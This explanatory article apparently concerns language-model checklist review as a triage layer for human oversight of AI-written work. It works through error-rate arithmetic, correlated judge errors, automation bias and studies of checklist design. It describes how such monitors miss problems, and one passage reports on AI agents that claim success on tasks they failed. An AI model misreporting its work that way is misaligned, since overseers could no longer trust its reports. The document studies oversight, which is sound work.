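# Checklist review by language models as a way to direct human oversight

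## How checklist review works and why people want it

In checklist review, a language model answers a fixed list of yes/no questions about each part of a long document, and a person reads the parts where an answer points to a problem. The model acts as a triage layer, an automated first pass that determines which material a person looks at and how closely. Researchers have designed such tools for scientific manuscripts, AI model documentation and engineering safety cases. The same method could be used to review the work of an AI system that produces more than its supervisors can read.

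### A safety report, step by step

Suppose an AI company has a 40-page safety report on a new model, written by another model. The report describes tests of whether the new model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A reviewer has to decide whether it gives outsiders enough information to judge those tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, sets out 28 criteria in six categories and also serves as a checklist for people who grade reports.

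The reviewer first turns each criterion into an item, which is a yes-or-no question such as "Does the report give the number of people in the human comparison group?" In practice, some criteria bundle several requirements and need splitting, but here each criterion becomes one item. A program then cuts the report into 20 sections of about two pages and calls the model once for each pairing of a section with an item. Each call, or check, gives the model the section, the question and an instruction to quote the words that support its answer. With 28 items, this makes 560 checks.

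The program next has to combine 560 answers, and the right rule depends on the question. If an item asks about something that should not be there, such as a claim that contradicts the table beside it, one bad answer for one section is enough to raise a flag. For the question about the comparison group, the number belongs in only one place, so the model will correctly answer "no" for 19 sections, and the program should raise a flag only if the answer is "no" for all 20. A single mistaken "yes" anywhere in the report therefore hides the gap. A strict reviewer may also require every item to pass before the report passes, but this produces more false flags as the list of items grows.

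The reviewer receives the flagged material, meaning the passages where the model reported a problem, each with its checklist item and quotation. The rest is cleared material. A quotation is quick to verify, and a program can confirm that the words occur in the report. But some problems are missing content, which cannot be quoted, so the reviewer must either search all 40 pages or trust the model. Such gaps are common in AI documentation. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside AI models, and found that only about 65% contained anything on safety evaluation.

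Working tools look much like the invented case. *CheckSupport* (2026) fills in the checklists for manuscript submissions. It splits the manuscript into windows of 5,000 characters, uses a model to extract the passages relevant to each part of the checklist, and then answers each item separately from those extracts and a little surrounding text. The prompts tell the model to say when required information is absent. A weakness of this design is that any sentence the extraction step drops will look absent to every later check. *RegCheck* (2026) compares a published study with its registration, the plan that researchers file in advance, and prints excerpts from both documents beside each verdict. Its verdicts sensibly include "insufficient evidence", because forcing an uncertain model to answer yes or no produces false alarms or undeserved clearances.

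The checks cost very little. In a separate exercise, Mamirov and colleagues had three models judge how fully the public documentation of 50 AI models covered 23 topics, and took the majority verdict. The run cost under $3, or less than a tenth of a cent per judgment. At that rate, the 560 checks on the safety report would cost about 50 cents.

### Dividing the document and dividing the standard

The worked case divides the work in two ways, which are best considered separately because they fail differently. Splitting the document into sections gives the model a short text to read and shows the reviewer where a problem is, but it hides any problem that spans two sections. If page 6 reports 30 test participants and page 31 reports 45, each section looks sound when read alone.

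A checklist splits the standard into narrow questions that the model answers one at a time, so a good general impression cannot replace an answer. The drawback is that nobody looks for problems the checklist doesn't cover. A reviewer reading with an open mind might notice that an experiment makes no sense, but a checklist review will catch this only if the checklist includes a question about it.

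A system can make either division without the other. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits the standard into yes/no questions but leaves the text whole, and it puts several questions into each call to save money. A pilot comparison with one question per call showed no noticeable difference, but the texts were summaries and single turns of conversation, so the result is weak evidence about a 40-page report. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) is a software library that gathers the published checklist methods. It lets the user choose either setting.

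### Counting hits and misses

Measuring how well a triage layer works requires counting how many items it flagged and cleared correctly and incorrectly. In an example with invented numbers, 50 reports like the one above contain 1,000 sections in total.

| | Section has a problem | Section is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

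Prevalence is the share of the material that has a problem, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, which lawyers and computer scientists call recall, is the share of real problems that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound material that the model clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%.

Those last two rates describe how the model treats sections already known to have a problem or to be sound. A reviewer knows only the model's verdict, and so needs two other rates. Precision (in medicine, the positive predictive value) is the share of flags that point to a real problem. Here it is 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half the flags waste the reviewer's time. The elusion rate is the share of cleared material that does have a problem, here 20 of 830, or 2.4%. This rate is low even though the model missed a fifth of all the problems, because most sections were sound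 to begin with.

Whether triage helps depends on what the reviewer would have found without the model, which these figures don't show. Suppose a reviewer who reads all 1,000 sections gets tired and finds 60 of the 100 problems. Given only the 170 flagged sections, which contain 80 of the problems, the same reviewer finds 76, or 16 more. A more patient reviewer, who would have found 90 by reading everything, would find 14 fewer with triage if they also found 76 in the flagged sections.

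### What the reviewer does with cleared material

That comparison assumed that the reviewer ignores everything the model cleared. This saves the most time, but all 20 problems the model missed go undetected.

A reviewer may skim the cleared sections instead. How many missed problems this catches depends on how closely the reviewer reads, and reviewers under pressure may read less closely. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, so any harm from less careful reading did not show up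 in those measures.

Skimming is also harder to trust when a machine wrote the text. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that academic reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. Readers who skim rely on these signs, but language models can produce clear, thorough prose whatever the quality of the underlying work.

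Sampling means carefully reading a random selection of the cleared sections. It recovers few of the missed problems directly, but it is the only one of these options that gives an estimate of the elusion rate. When misses are rare, the sample has to be large. In the example, a reviewer would have to read about 90 of the 830 cleared sections to have a 90% chance of finding even one of the 20 problems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, make a similar calculation for random audits of research work. For a 90% chance of finding a failure, 9 audits are enough if a quarter of the work is faulty, and 45 if one piece in twenty is. All of these figures hold only if the reviewer recognises a problem on seeing it.

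### Errors that belong to the reviewer

People do not always recognise a problem when they see it, and a machine's verdict can make them worse at it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own checking. It leads to commission errors, in which a reviewer accepts a wrong flag, and omission errors, in which a reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Complacency is a related problem in which a reviewer pays less attention to some material because they believe an automated system is handling it.

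An omission error occurs when a reviewer overlooks a problem of any kind, including a wrong number in plain view. The similar wording makes it easy to confuse with missing content, which is a fault in the document itself. For example, a safety report might not give the size of its comparison group.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, explicitly mentions automation bias and obliges providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets human overseers remain aware of it. Under *Article 113*, which the EU amended in July 2026, this obligation will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

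### Where the method came from

Yes/no checklists for model judges came into use around 2024 because the usual way of grading text was unreliable. Evaluators had been asking a model to grade a summary from 1 to 5 on a quality such as coherence, and different models gave different grades. In CheckEval, people break each quality into narrower parts and write yes/no questions for them. A model then adds more questions and filters out the poor ones. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. Across 12 judge models, this raised the average agreement between judges by 0.45. Lee and colleagues had people choose the parts because models tended to confuse one quality with another when choosing them.

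TICK, which Cook and colleagues published in the same year, automates more of the process. As Zhou and Tan describe it, a single model call turns the user's instruction into a list of questions, and the score is again the share that pass. Zhou and Tan tested their own version on 100 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be preferred. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10, with 15 ties. However, *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) later found that checklists do not always improve a model's evaluations.

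I would be wary of carrying the early results over to triage in any case, and the reason lies in how the answers combine.

One wrong answer in twenty moves a quality score by only 0.05, because the score is an average. The same error can do more harm in triage, where the answers decide what a person reviews, because it can clear the only serious problem in the report. Agreement between several models doesn't rule this out, since they can all miss the same problem.

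### Why attention is scarce

The idea of using AI to help people supervise AI is older than these checklists. It is usually called scalable oversight, though some researchers call it amplified oversight. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions that address different problems. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the task as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI, where the problem is scarce attention. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at the relevant skills, so the material may be too hard for the supervisor.

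Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before it exceeds what experts can understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In public AI projects from 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per line of code fell by roughly half between early 2024 and mid-2026. This drop is at most weak evidence that volume is overwhelming reviewers, because comments per line also fall when code gets longer or needs less correction, and the share of changes without detected AI use that humans reviewed stayed at about 80%.

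Other fields have the same problem. Kostakos observes that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Some documents were too long to review easily well before language models. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which turns the review criteria for safety cases into prompts, cites an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

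If the main problem is the volume of material, checklist triage is a natural response, since a model can do much of the reading and save reviewers' limited time. It helps much less when the material is hard to judge, because a flag is useful only to a person who can look at the passage and tell whether the model is right.

Bodkin and colleagues would not accept checklist review as a replacement for human understanding, even where it finds every defect. In their view, approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and a reviewer who reads only flagged passages may understand little of the whole. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without an AI system's help. A failed audit would halt any release that depends on the work until someone can show that they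 understand it. No leading AI company has tried the proposal yet.

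## The arithmetic of screening with many items

Any model misses some defects and raises some false alarms, and small error rates add up when it answers thousands of questions.

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 sections against a 12-item checklist, which makes 12,000 checks, and 1% of those checks have a real problem to find. Suppose also that the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Most people would call this a good model.

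### From error rates to flags

The model flags 108 of the 120 real problems and misses 12. The other 11,880 checks concern sound material, and the model wrongly flags 3% of those, or about 356. The reviewer therefore receives about 464 flags, 108 of which identify real problems. Precision is only 23%, even though the model gives the right answer in 97% of its checks.

To do the same calculation for any model, write s for sensitivity, p for prevalence and f for the false-flag rate, which is 1 minus specificity. Real flags make up s·p of all checks and false flags make up f·(1 − p), so:

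precision = s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

Missed problems make up (1 − s)·p of all checks, and correctly cleared material makes up (1 − f)·(1 − p), so:

elusion rate = (1 − s)·p / [(1 − s)·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p)]

In the example, the elusion rate is 12 in 11,536 cleared checks, or 0.1%, even though the model missed a tenth of the problems. A model that never flagged anything would have an elusion rate of only 1%, so the figure means little unless it is compared with the prevalence. A random sample would need about 2,000 cleared checks to have a 90% chance of including even one of the 12 misses.

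Precision depends mostly on the ratio of the sensitivity s to the false-flag rate f. In the example the ratio is 30, so a flag multiplies the odds of a real problem by 30, from 1:99 to about 30:99. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only from 23% to 25%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 3% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that look for faulty references in papers, shows how bad the ratio can get. If 2% of references are faulty, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false. Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer of the faulty references but reached 9.3% because it raised far fewer false alarms. Both models are now old, but a flag from GPT-5.1 only doubled the odds that a reference was faulty, far below a factor of 30.

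Test sets can hide low precision, because problems are usually much more common in them than in real material. In *TRIAGE-CPG*, Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) had eight models sort Windows programs into harmless, suspicious and malicious, using a sample that was half malware. The best model held back 77% of the malware and cleared 94% of the harmless programs. On that sample, 93% of the programs it held back were malware. If malware made up 1% of incoming programs, the same error rates would give a precision of 11%.

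The share of material that a model flags is a poor estimate of how common problems are. In the example, the model flags 3.9% of checks, nearly four times the true rate of problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when violations are rare, false positives distort the measured rate much more than misses do.

A model that misses most problems can also understate how common they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined language models used to judge AI agents that handle transactions, and found that they caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. In one set of conversations, the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

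A standard correction estimates prevalence as (flag rate − f) / (s − f). In the example it correctly gives 1%, but someone who believed the false-flag rate was 3.5% instead of 3% would get 0.4%. Few users will know the error rates precisely enough to use this correction.

### Any flag or two flags

A reviewer often receives whole sections rather than single checks. If any flag is enough to send a section to the reviewer, a sound section avoids review only when it passes all 12 checks. If errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.97^12, or 69%, so the reviewer receives 31% of the sound sections. With the 28-item safety-report checklist described earlier, only 43% of sound sections would avoid review. For 95% to avoid review with a 12-item list, each item would need a specificity of 99.6%.

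Suppose also that the 120 problems are in 120 different sections. The model then flags 269 of the 880 sound sections and 111 of the 120 faulty ones. It detects only 108 of the problems, but in about three of the sections where it misses the problem, it raises a false alarm on another item. A reviewer who reads the whole section may still find the problem, but one who checks only the flagged question will not.

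Counting by section also changes the elusion rate. The 619 cleared sections contain about nine problems, a rate of 1.4%, which is more than ten times the rate for single checks. Both rates describe the same review, so anyone who quotes an elusion rate should state its unit.

Sending a section to the reviewer only when at least two items flag it cuts the share of sound sections sent from 31% to 5%, but a section with one problem then reaches the reviewer only 26% of the time. Such a section usually needs a false alarm on another item to get its second flag. The 12 items check different things, so there is no reason to expect a report that omits its sample size to fail on anything else.

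It makes more sense to ask the same question twice, perhaps of two different models. If either flag counts, sensitivity rises to 99% and specificity falls to 94%. If both models must flag the check, sensitivity falls to 81% and specificity rises to 99.9%. These figures come from multiplying the error rates, which is valid only if the second model's errors are independent of the first's. Under that assumption, both trades look excellent.

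### Why the products fail

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from medicine, in which 1,309 patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test had a sensitivity and a specificity of about 90%. If the two tests' errors were independent, counting either positive result would give a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 81%. The actual figures were 90% and 86%, because the second test missed the one cancer that the first had missed, and many of its false alarms were in patients who had already had one. The sensitivity is very uncertain because only ten patients had cancer, but the specificity is based on the other 1,299.

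Language models share errors too, including models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent.

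Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation r, the number is k / [1 + (k − 1)·r]. Nine models at 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. Some of the shared errors may occur on sentences that people also find ambiguous, though Kohli estimates that shared difficulty accounts for only a small part of the panel's shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder effect, with ten judges worth 3.5 independent ones. It also found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

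Applying a correlation of r = 0.39 to the two-model check gives a rough estimate of how much shared errors weaken it. The chance that both models miss a problem is (1 − s)² + r·s·(1 − s), which comes to 4.5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The same adjustment applies to false alarms.

| Rule for each check | Problems found, of 120 | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 108 | 356 |
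| Either of two flags, independent errors | 119 | 702 |
| Either of two flags, correlated errors | 115 | 567 |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 97 | 11 |
| Both must flag, correlated errors | 101 | 146 |

When either flag counts, the pair finds fewer problems and raises fewer false alarms than the simple products predict. When both must flag, it finds slightly more problems than predicted but raises 13 times as many false alarms, so a team that chose this rule expecting 11 false alarms would get about 140.

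A single model's errors also cluster. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The model accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and errors also tended to occur in the same answers. Clustering within a text may come partly from a halo effect, in which a general impression of the text affects the marks on every criterion. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in models that marked essays, although human markers showed it at least as strongly on the same essay sets.

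How this affects the 69% depends on where the errors cluster. Suppose the false flags in the example all came from one badly worded item, which wrongly flagged 36% of sound sections. Then 64% of sound sections would get no flags, compared with 69% before. If the false flags all came from a tenth of the sections, perhaps those with messy tables, and each check there had a 30% chance of a false flag, 90% of sound sections would get no flags. The average false-flag rate is 3% in both cases. A team can fix a badly worded item by rewriting it, but will find it only by counting errors for each item separately.

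For missing content, multiplying across sections lowers sensitivity, because one mistaken "yes" in any section hides the gap. If the model makes that mistake in 1% of sections, it will flag a gap in a 20-section report 82% of the time. At 3%, the figure is 54%. At Zhu's 10.4%, it would be 11%, but that is too pessimistic, since many of Zhu's answers contained a decoy sentence on the same topic and most sections of a report would not. Sensitivity is lower still for longer documents and for models that interpret ambiguous text in the author's favor.

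### Adding the reviewer

None of this yet includes a person. Let c be the chance that the reviewer confirms a real problem when the model flags it, and h₁ the chance that the reviewer finds a problem in material the model cleared. The model flags a share s of the problems and misses the rest, so model and reviewer together find:

s·c + (1 − s)·h₁

Let h₀ be the chance that the same reviewer would find a problem unaided, in the same working time. Triage helps if the first quantity is larger than h₀. Provided that c is larger than h₁, rearranging gives a minimum sensitivity:

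s > (h₀ − h₁) / (c − h₁)

The break-even sensitivity is 0.55 / 0.80, or about 0.69, for a reviewer who would find 60% of problems unaided, confirms 85% of true flags and finds 5% of the problems in cleared material. The model in the example has a sensitivity of 0.90, so with its help the reviewer finds 77% of the 120 problems, or about 92, compared with 72 alone. With a model whose sensitivity is 0.60, the reviewer would find about 64, which is fewer than without it.

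| Situation | h₀ | c | h₁ | Break-even sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Reviewer still reads cleared material with some care | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Reviewer ignores cleared material | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Reviewer has little time | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Patient, skilled reviewer | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Reviewer dismisses more true flags | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

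Complacency lowers h₁ and so raises the model's break-even sensitivity. Most of the increase comes when a reviewer stops reading cleared material carefully and starts skimming it. Going from a quick skim to ignoring the material altogether raises the break-even sensitivity only from 0.69 to 0.71.

Scarce time has a much larger effect, in the other direction. A reviewer who could find only 30% of the problems alone gains from a model that catches barely a third of them, while even the 90% model slightly worsens the patient reviewer's results. People who disagree about whether triage works may be thinking of reviewers with different amounts of time.

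I expect users to overlook the last row, because specificity doesn't appear in the formula. It matters because it affects c. A reviewer who has just dismissed three false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too, and if c falls to h₀, no sensitivity below 100% is enough. False alarms also use up time that the reviewer could have spent on cleared material.

The formula has the same structure as a model for reading breast X-rays, in which software marks suspicious areas and a human reader decides. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) presents that model, which separates the reader's failures when the software succeeds from those when it fails. In the notation here, the gap c − h₁ measures how much the software's success affects the result. Each additional percentage point of sensitivity raises the share of problems found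 by 0.8 points in the starting case, but by only 0.55 if the reviewer still reads cleared material with some care.

Strigini and colleagues also warn against using averages. In their illustrative example, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult, and readers using the software miss 18.9% of all cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss the easy cancers lowers that rate only to 18.7%, because readers see most of those anyway. The same improvement on the difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although they are a ninth as common. A checklist designer should therefore put effort into the items where reviewers most need help, even if the model's average score hardly changes.

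A low h₁ can have two causes. The problems the model misses may also be hard for people, in which case more careful reading would recover few of them, or the model's clearance may have made the reviewer less careful. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tried to separate these causes. In the study, 20 film readers saw a set of X-rays with marks from detection software, and 19 other readers saw the same set without them. The set contained 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Readers with the marks found 52% of the cancers on average, significantly fewer than readers without them, and the gap was widest on the cancers the software had missed.

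Both groups saw the same cancers, so difficulty alone cannot explain the gap. But the researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, so differences between the readers may explain some of it. The software's sensitivity on this deliberately difficult set was only 33%, well below the break-even value in most rows of the table.

### When there is no time for every flag

If the reviewer has time to check only 200 of the 464 flags and takes them in random order, about 47 of those checked will be real. The model's effective sensitivity then falls from 90% to 39%. A perfect ranking would put all 108 real flags in the first 200, so ranking the flags well can help more than improving the detector.

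*Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that when the number of human reviews is fixed, only the order of the model's scores matters. The scores therefore don't need to be accurate probabilities, and it does no harm if they are all too high. The ranking can also come from something other than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that report success on a task they have failed. A small classifier that mainly counts words found four to eight times as many of these cases per unit of human review as the best model judge. However, when the classifier flagged a tenth of the runs, half of its flags were false.

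*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues for ranking answers by what a review would achieve, instead of the more obvious ranking by risk of error. Its score multiplies the risk of an error by its severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divides by the cost of the review. An answer with a wrong number that a reviewer can correct from the cited table would rank above an answer that is more likely to be wrong but whose error is hard to identify.

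They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Under both rankings, nearly all the reviewed answers were wrong, which left 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. But ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that the available evidence could correct, while ranking by review value selected about 102. If only these correctable errors count as removed, 88% of the errors remained after ranking by risk and 72% after ranking by review value.

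This was a simulation without human reviewers. The researchers planted the errors and set the values for severity and ease of correction by hand. These values favoured the same kinds of error that the scoring treated as correctable, so an improvement was likely. The improvement disappeared when the researchers raised the ease-of-correction values by a fixed amount.

I think the principle is sound, but this particular ranking worries me for oversight. The review-value ranking selected nearly all the altered numbers but none of the answers that overstated how far a finding applies. It also left more severity-weighted error than the risk ranking did. Someone deciding whether to trust a safety report may care most about an overstated conclusion, and can reject it without knowing how to repair it.

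Any ranking also depends on the model giving a warning sign when it is wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small models on about 6,100 questions about company filings, asking each question eight more times to see whether the answer changed. When all eight repeats matched the first answer, that answer was still wrong 15–23% of the time. A system that sends only uncertain answers to a person would miss these errors.

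Wang then compared ways of choosing which 20% of answers to review. Random choice would have caught 20% of all errors. For Qwen3-8B, asking the model whether its own answer was true caught 37%, and a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, caught 45%. The difference was larger for the confident errors. Across the three models, methods based on the output caught 7–25% of them, and methods based on internal activity caught 26–40%.

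The models' answers and errors were real, but Wang calculated the review results afterwards, without human reviewers. The probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. It also lost much of its accuracy on a second set of financial questions. Larger models may behave differently. In a checklist system, the "insufficient evidence" verdict catches doubtful clearances but leaves confident mistakes among the cleared items.

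One answer is to spend part of the budget on that pile. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (November 2026), Chohlas-Wood simulated this for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the benefit costs. The simulation estimated how many of the 27 jurisdictions above that threshold could get below it by checking cases before payment.

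The simulation used real records of past payment errors but no real AI system. It assumed that an AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the case file, such as a mistyped wage, but could not detect income that an applicant never reported. Checking a flag took five minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time. An ordinary check of one part of a case took ten minutes and succeeded half the time.

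Checking AI flags alone brought 19 of the 27 jurisdictions below the threshold. Ordinary review, which took cases in order of a statistical risk score, brought 25 below it. The combined method, in which reviewers checked the flags first and then searched the unflagged cases, brought 26. In jurisdictions where both ordinary review and the combined method worked, ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much.

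| Simulated assumption | AI flags alone | Flags, then ordinary review of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI can detect fewer types of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can detect more types of error | 27 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of the flagged errors they check | 17 | 24 |

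Relying on flags alone succeeded in 14 to 27 jurisdictions, depending on which errors the AI could detect. When unflagged cases also received ordinary review, the range narrowed to 25 to 27. The break-even formula would suggest this result, since searching cleared material raises h₁ and makes the model's sensitivity matter less.

The cost advantage is less certain, because Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags would be real and did not vary that share separately. At 80%, a reviewer spends about six minutes on flags for each real error. At 23%, the share in the 12,000-check example, the reviewer would spend more than 21 minutes. The study also tested doubling the time per flag, which raises the cost of checking flags as much as if only 40% were real, and ordinary review alone was still about four times as expensive as the combination. It has no result for a share as low as 23%.

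The combined method missed other errors in cases that already carried a flag, because reviewers checked only the flag. This is why the last row of the table is worse for the combined method than the row with weaker detection. Ordinary review could still catch an unflagged error, but a flagged error that the reviewer failed to correct was not reviewed again. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions fell below the line, usually at a higher cost.

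## Controlled comparisons of checklist designs

The calculations above treat a model's error rates as fixed, but a checklist's content and layout can change them. Researchers measure this by giving the same model the same documents with different instructions. They usually compare a checklist with an overall judgment, in which the model gives a single verdict on the material.

### Listing what is there or what should be there

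*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested four ways of asking a model whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. The model labeled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

A model can divide the answer, listing its claims and looking for each one in the reference, or divide the standard, listing the reference's claims and looking for each one in the answer. Zhang compared these two designs with a third in which the model makes both lists, and with an overall judgment whose prompt named completeness as a criterion.

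One question asked when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gave 28 July 1923 and added that work on the arch began only in October 1928. The answer gave only the 1923 date. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the answer into claims and checked each one, it rated the answer supported, because the only claim matched the reference and a checklist made from an answer cannot show what the answer omits. When it split the reference instead, the checklist also included the arch date, so it rated the answer partially supported.

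This question comes from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts. Zhang gave the models two answers to each of 200 ASQA questions, one complete and one containing half of the expected parts. The table shows the share of incomplete answers that each model recognised as incomplete.

| Model | Dividing the answer | Overall judgment | Dividing both | Dividing the standard |
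|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 61.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 52.0% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 62.0% | not tested | not tested |

Across complete and incomplete answers combined, dividing the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate than an overall judgment, while dividing the standard was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate and required the model to process only 28–29% more text. Making both lists required about a further third more text and gave worse results than dividing the standard alone.

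Telling the model to check for completeness did not improve the weaker design, in which it divided the answer into parts. On a sample of 50 answers, Opus scored 78% with this design, with or without that instruction, and 88–94% with three versions of the overall judgment. Longer output limits made no difference either.

The order changed when the error was a false claim in the answer. On TruthfulQA, where wrong answers mostly repeat popular misconceptions, dividing the answer into claims was at least as accurate as an overall judgment for all four models, and significantly more accurate for two. One answer said that people have to drive on the right side of the road, while the reference said it depends on the country. Opus called this unsupported when it divided the answer, but partially supported in its overall judgment. Dividing the answer lists the false claim separately, so the model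 can compare it with the reference.

On QAMPARI, whose answers are lists of names, the overall judgment was already over 99% accurate. Dividing the standard barely improved accuracy and used 63–69% more text.

The 28 criteria for a safety report break the standard it should meet into parts, so they are suited to finding missing content. A tool that splits the report itself into claims and verifies each one could confirm them all without anyone noticing that the report has no comparison group.

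### How complete is complete enough?

Zhang's complete answers were word-for-word copies of the reference, so they contained almost nothing that a model might wrongly flag. The test is therefore good evidence about sensitivity to omissions but weak evidence about specificity.

A smaller test suggests that dividing a standard into parts could lead judges to reject too many complete answers. Zhang had two models write 100 answers to ASQA questions and treated each full answer as complete. Judges accepted 19–36% of these answers when they split the standard into parts, compared with 30–74% when they judged each answer as a whole. Some of the rejected answers were incomplete, so the rate of false flags is unknown.

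People may also not want an answer to include everything in the reference. Zhang labelled 60 answers and accepted nine that the original labels marked as incomplete. One of them correctly gave the date when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, as the question asked, but omitted the date of its passage, which was also in the reference. Under Zhang's labels, dividing the standard came last for all three models tested, with 50 to 52 answers judged correctly, and dividing the answer came first, with 54 or 55. These differences are small and rely on a single labeller, but they come from a real disagreement about what the answer had to contain.

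A strict reading is often right for a safety report, because the criteria exist to make developers disclose particular facts. Strict reading does harm when the checklist includes things a good report doesn't need.

### What the items require

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured that harm. They invented 12 cloud computing systems, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and logging was off, so nobody could tell who had opened them. The model read the inventory and a short report on the system, then judged whether the report was correct.

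There were 24 correct reports and 48 with a single flaw. Each flawed report missed a problem, invented one, placed one on the wrong part of the system, or exaggerated what an attacker could do. The researchers wrote six checklist items for each system, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another twelve from the inventory alone. Under the all-must-pass rule, one unfavourable answer failed a report.

| Instructions to the judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught |
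|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written items | 95.8% | 100% |
| The same six items, read as one paragraph | 97.9% | 100% |
| Twelve model-written items | 4.2% | 100% |
| The same twelve items, read as one paragraph | 4.2% | 100% |

Most of the model-written items that failed a correct report sound reasonable but required something outside the task. One such item was "Does the report recommend disabling anonymous access?" The task was to report problems, so correct reports often contained no advice on fixing them. Errors on individual items compound when a report must pass every item, but here a single item of this kind could fail every correct report on a system.

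Changing the judge had little effect. With three Claude models as judges, 96–100% of correct reports passed the hand-written items and 0–4% passed the model-written items. Checklist length alone did not cause the failures. Going from two hand-written items to six raised the share of flaws caught from 52% to 100% without failing any more correct reports. When the model-written checklist was cut to its four most important items, only 21% of correct reports passed.

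The models' failures without a checklist are this experiment's best argument for using one. When the researchers asked only whether each report was correct, all three models passed every correct report. But they also passed most of the 12 reports that missed a planted problem, even though the inventory they were given listed that problem. Sonnet passed all 12, Haiku passed 10 and Opus passed 9.

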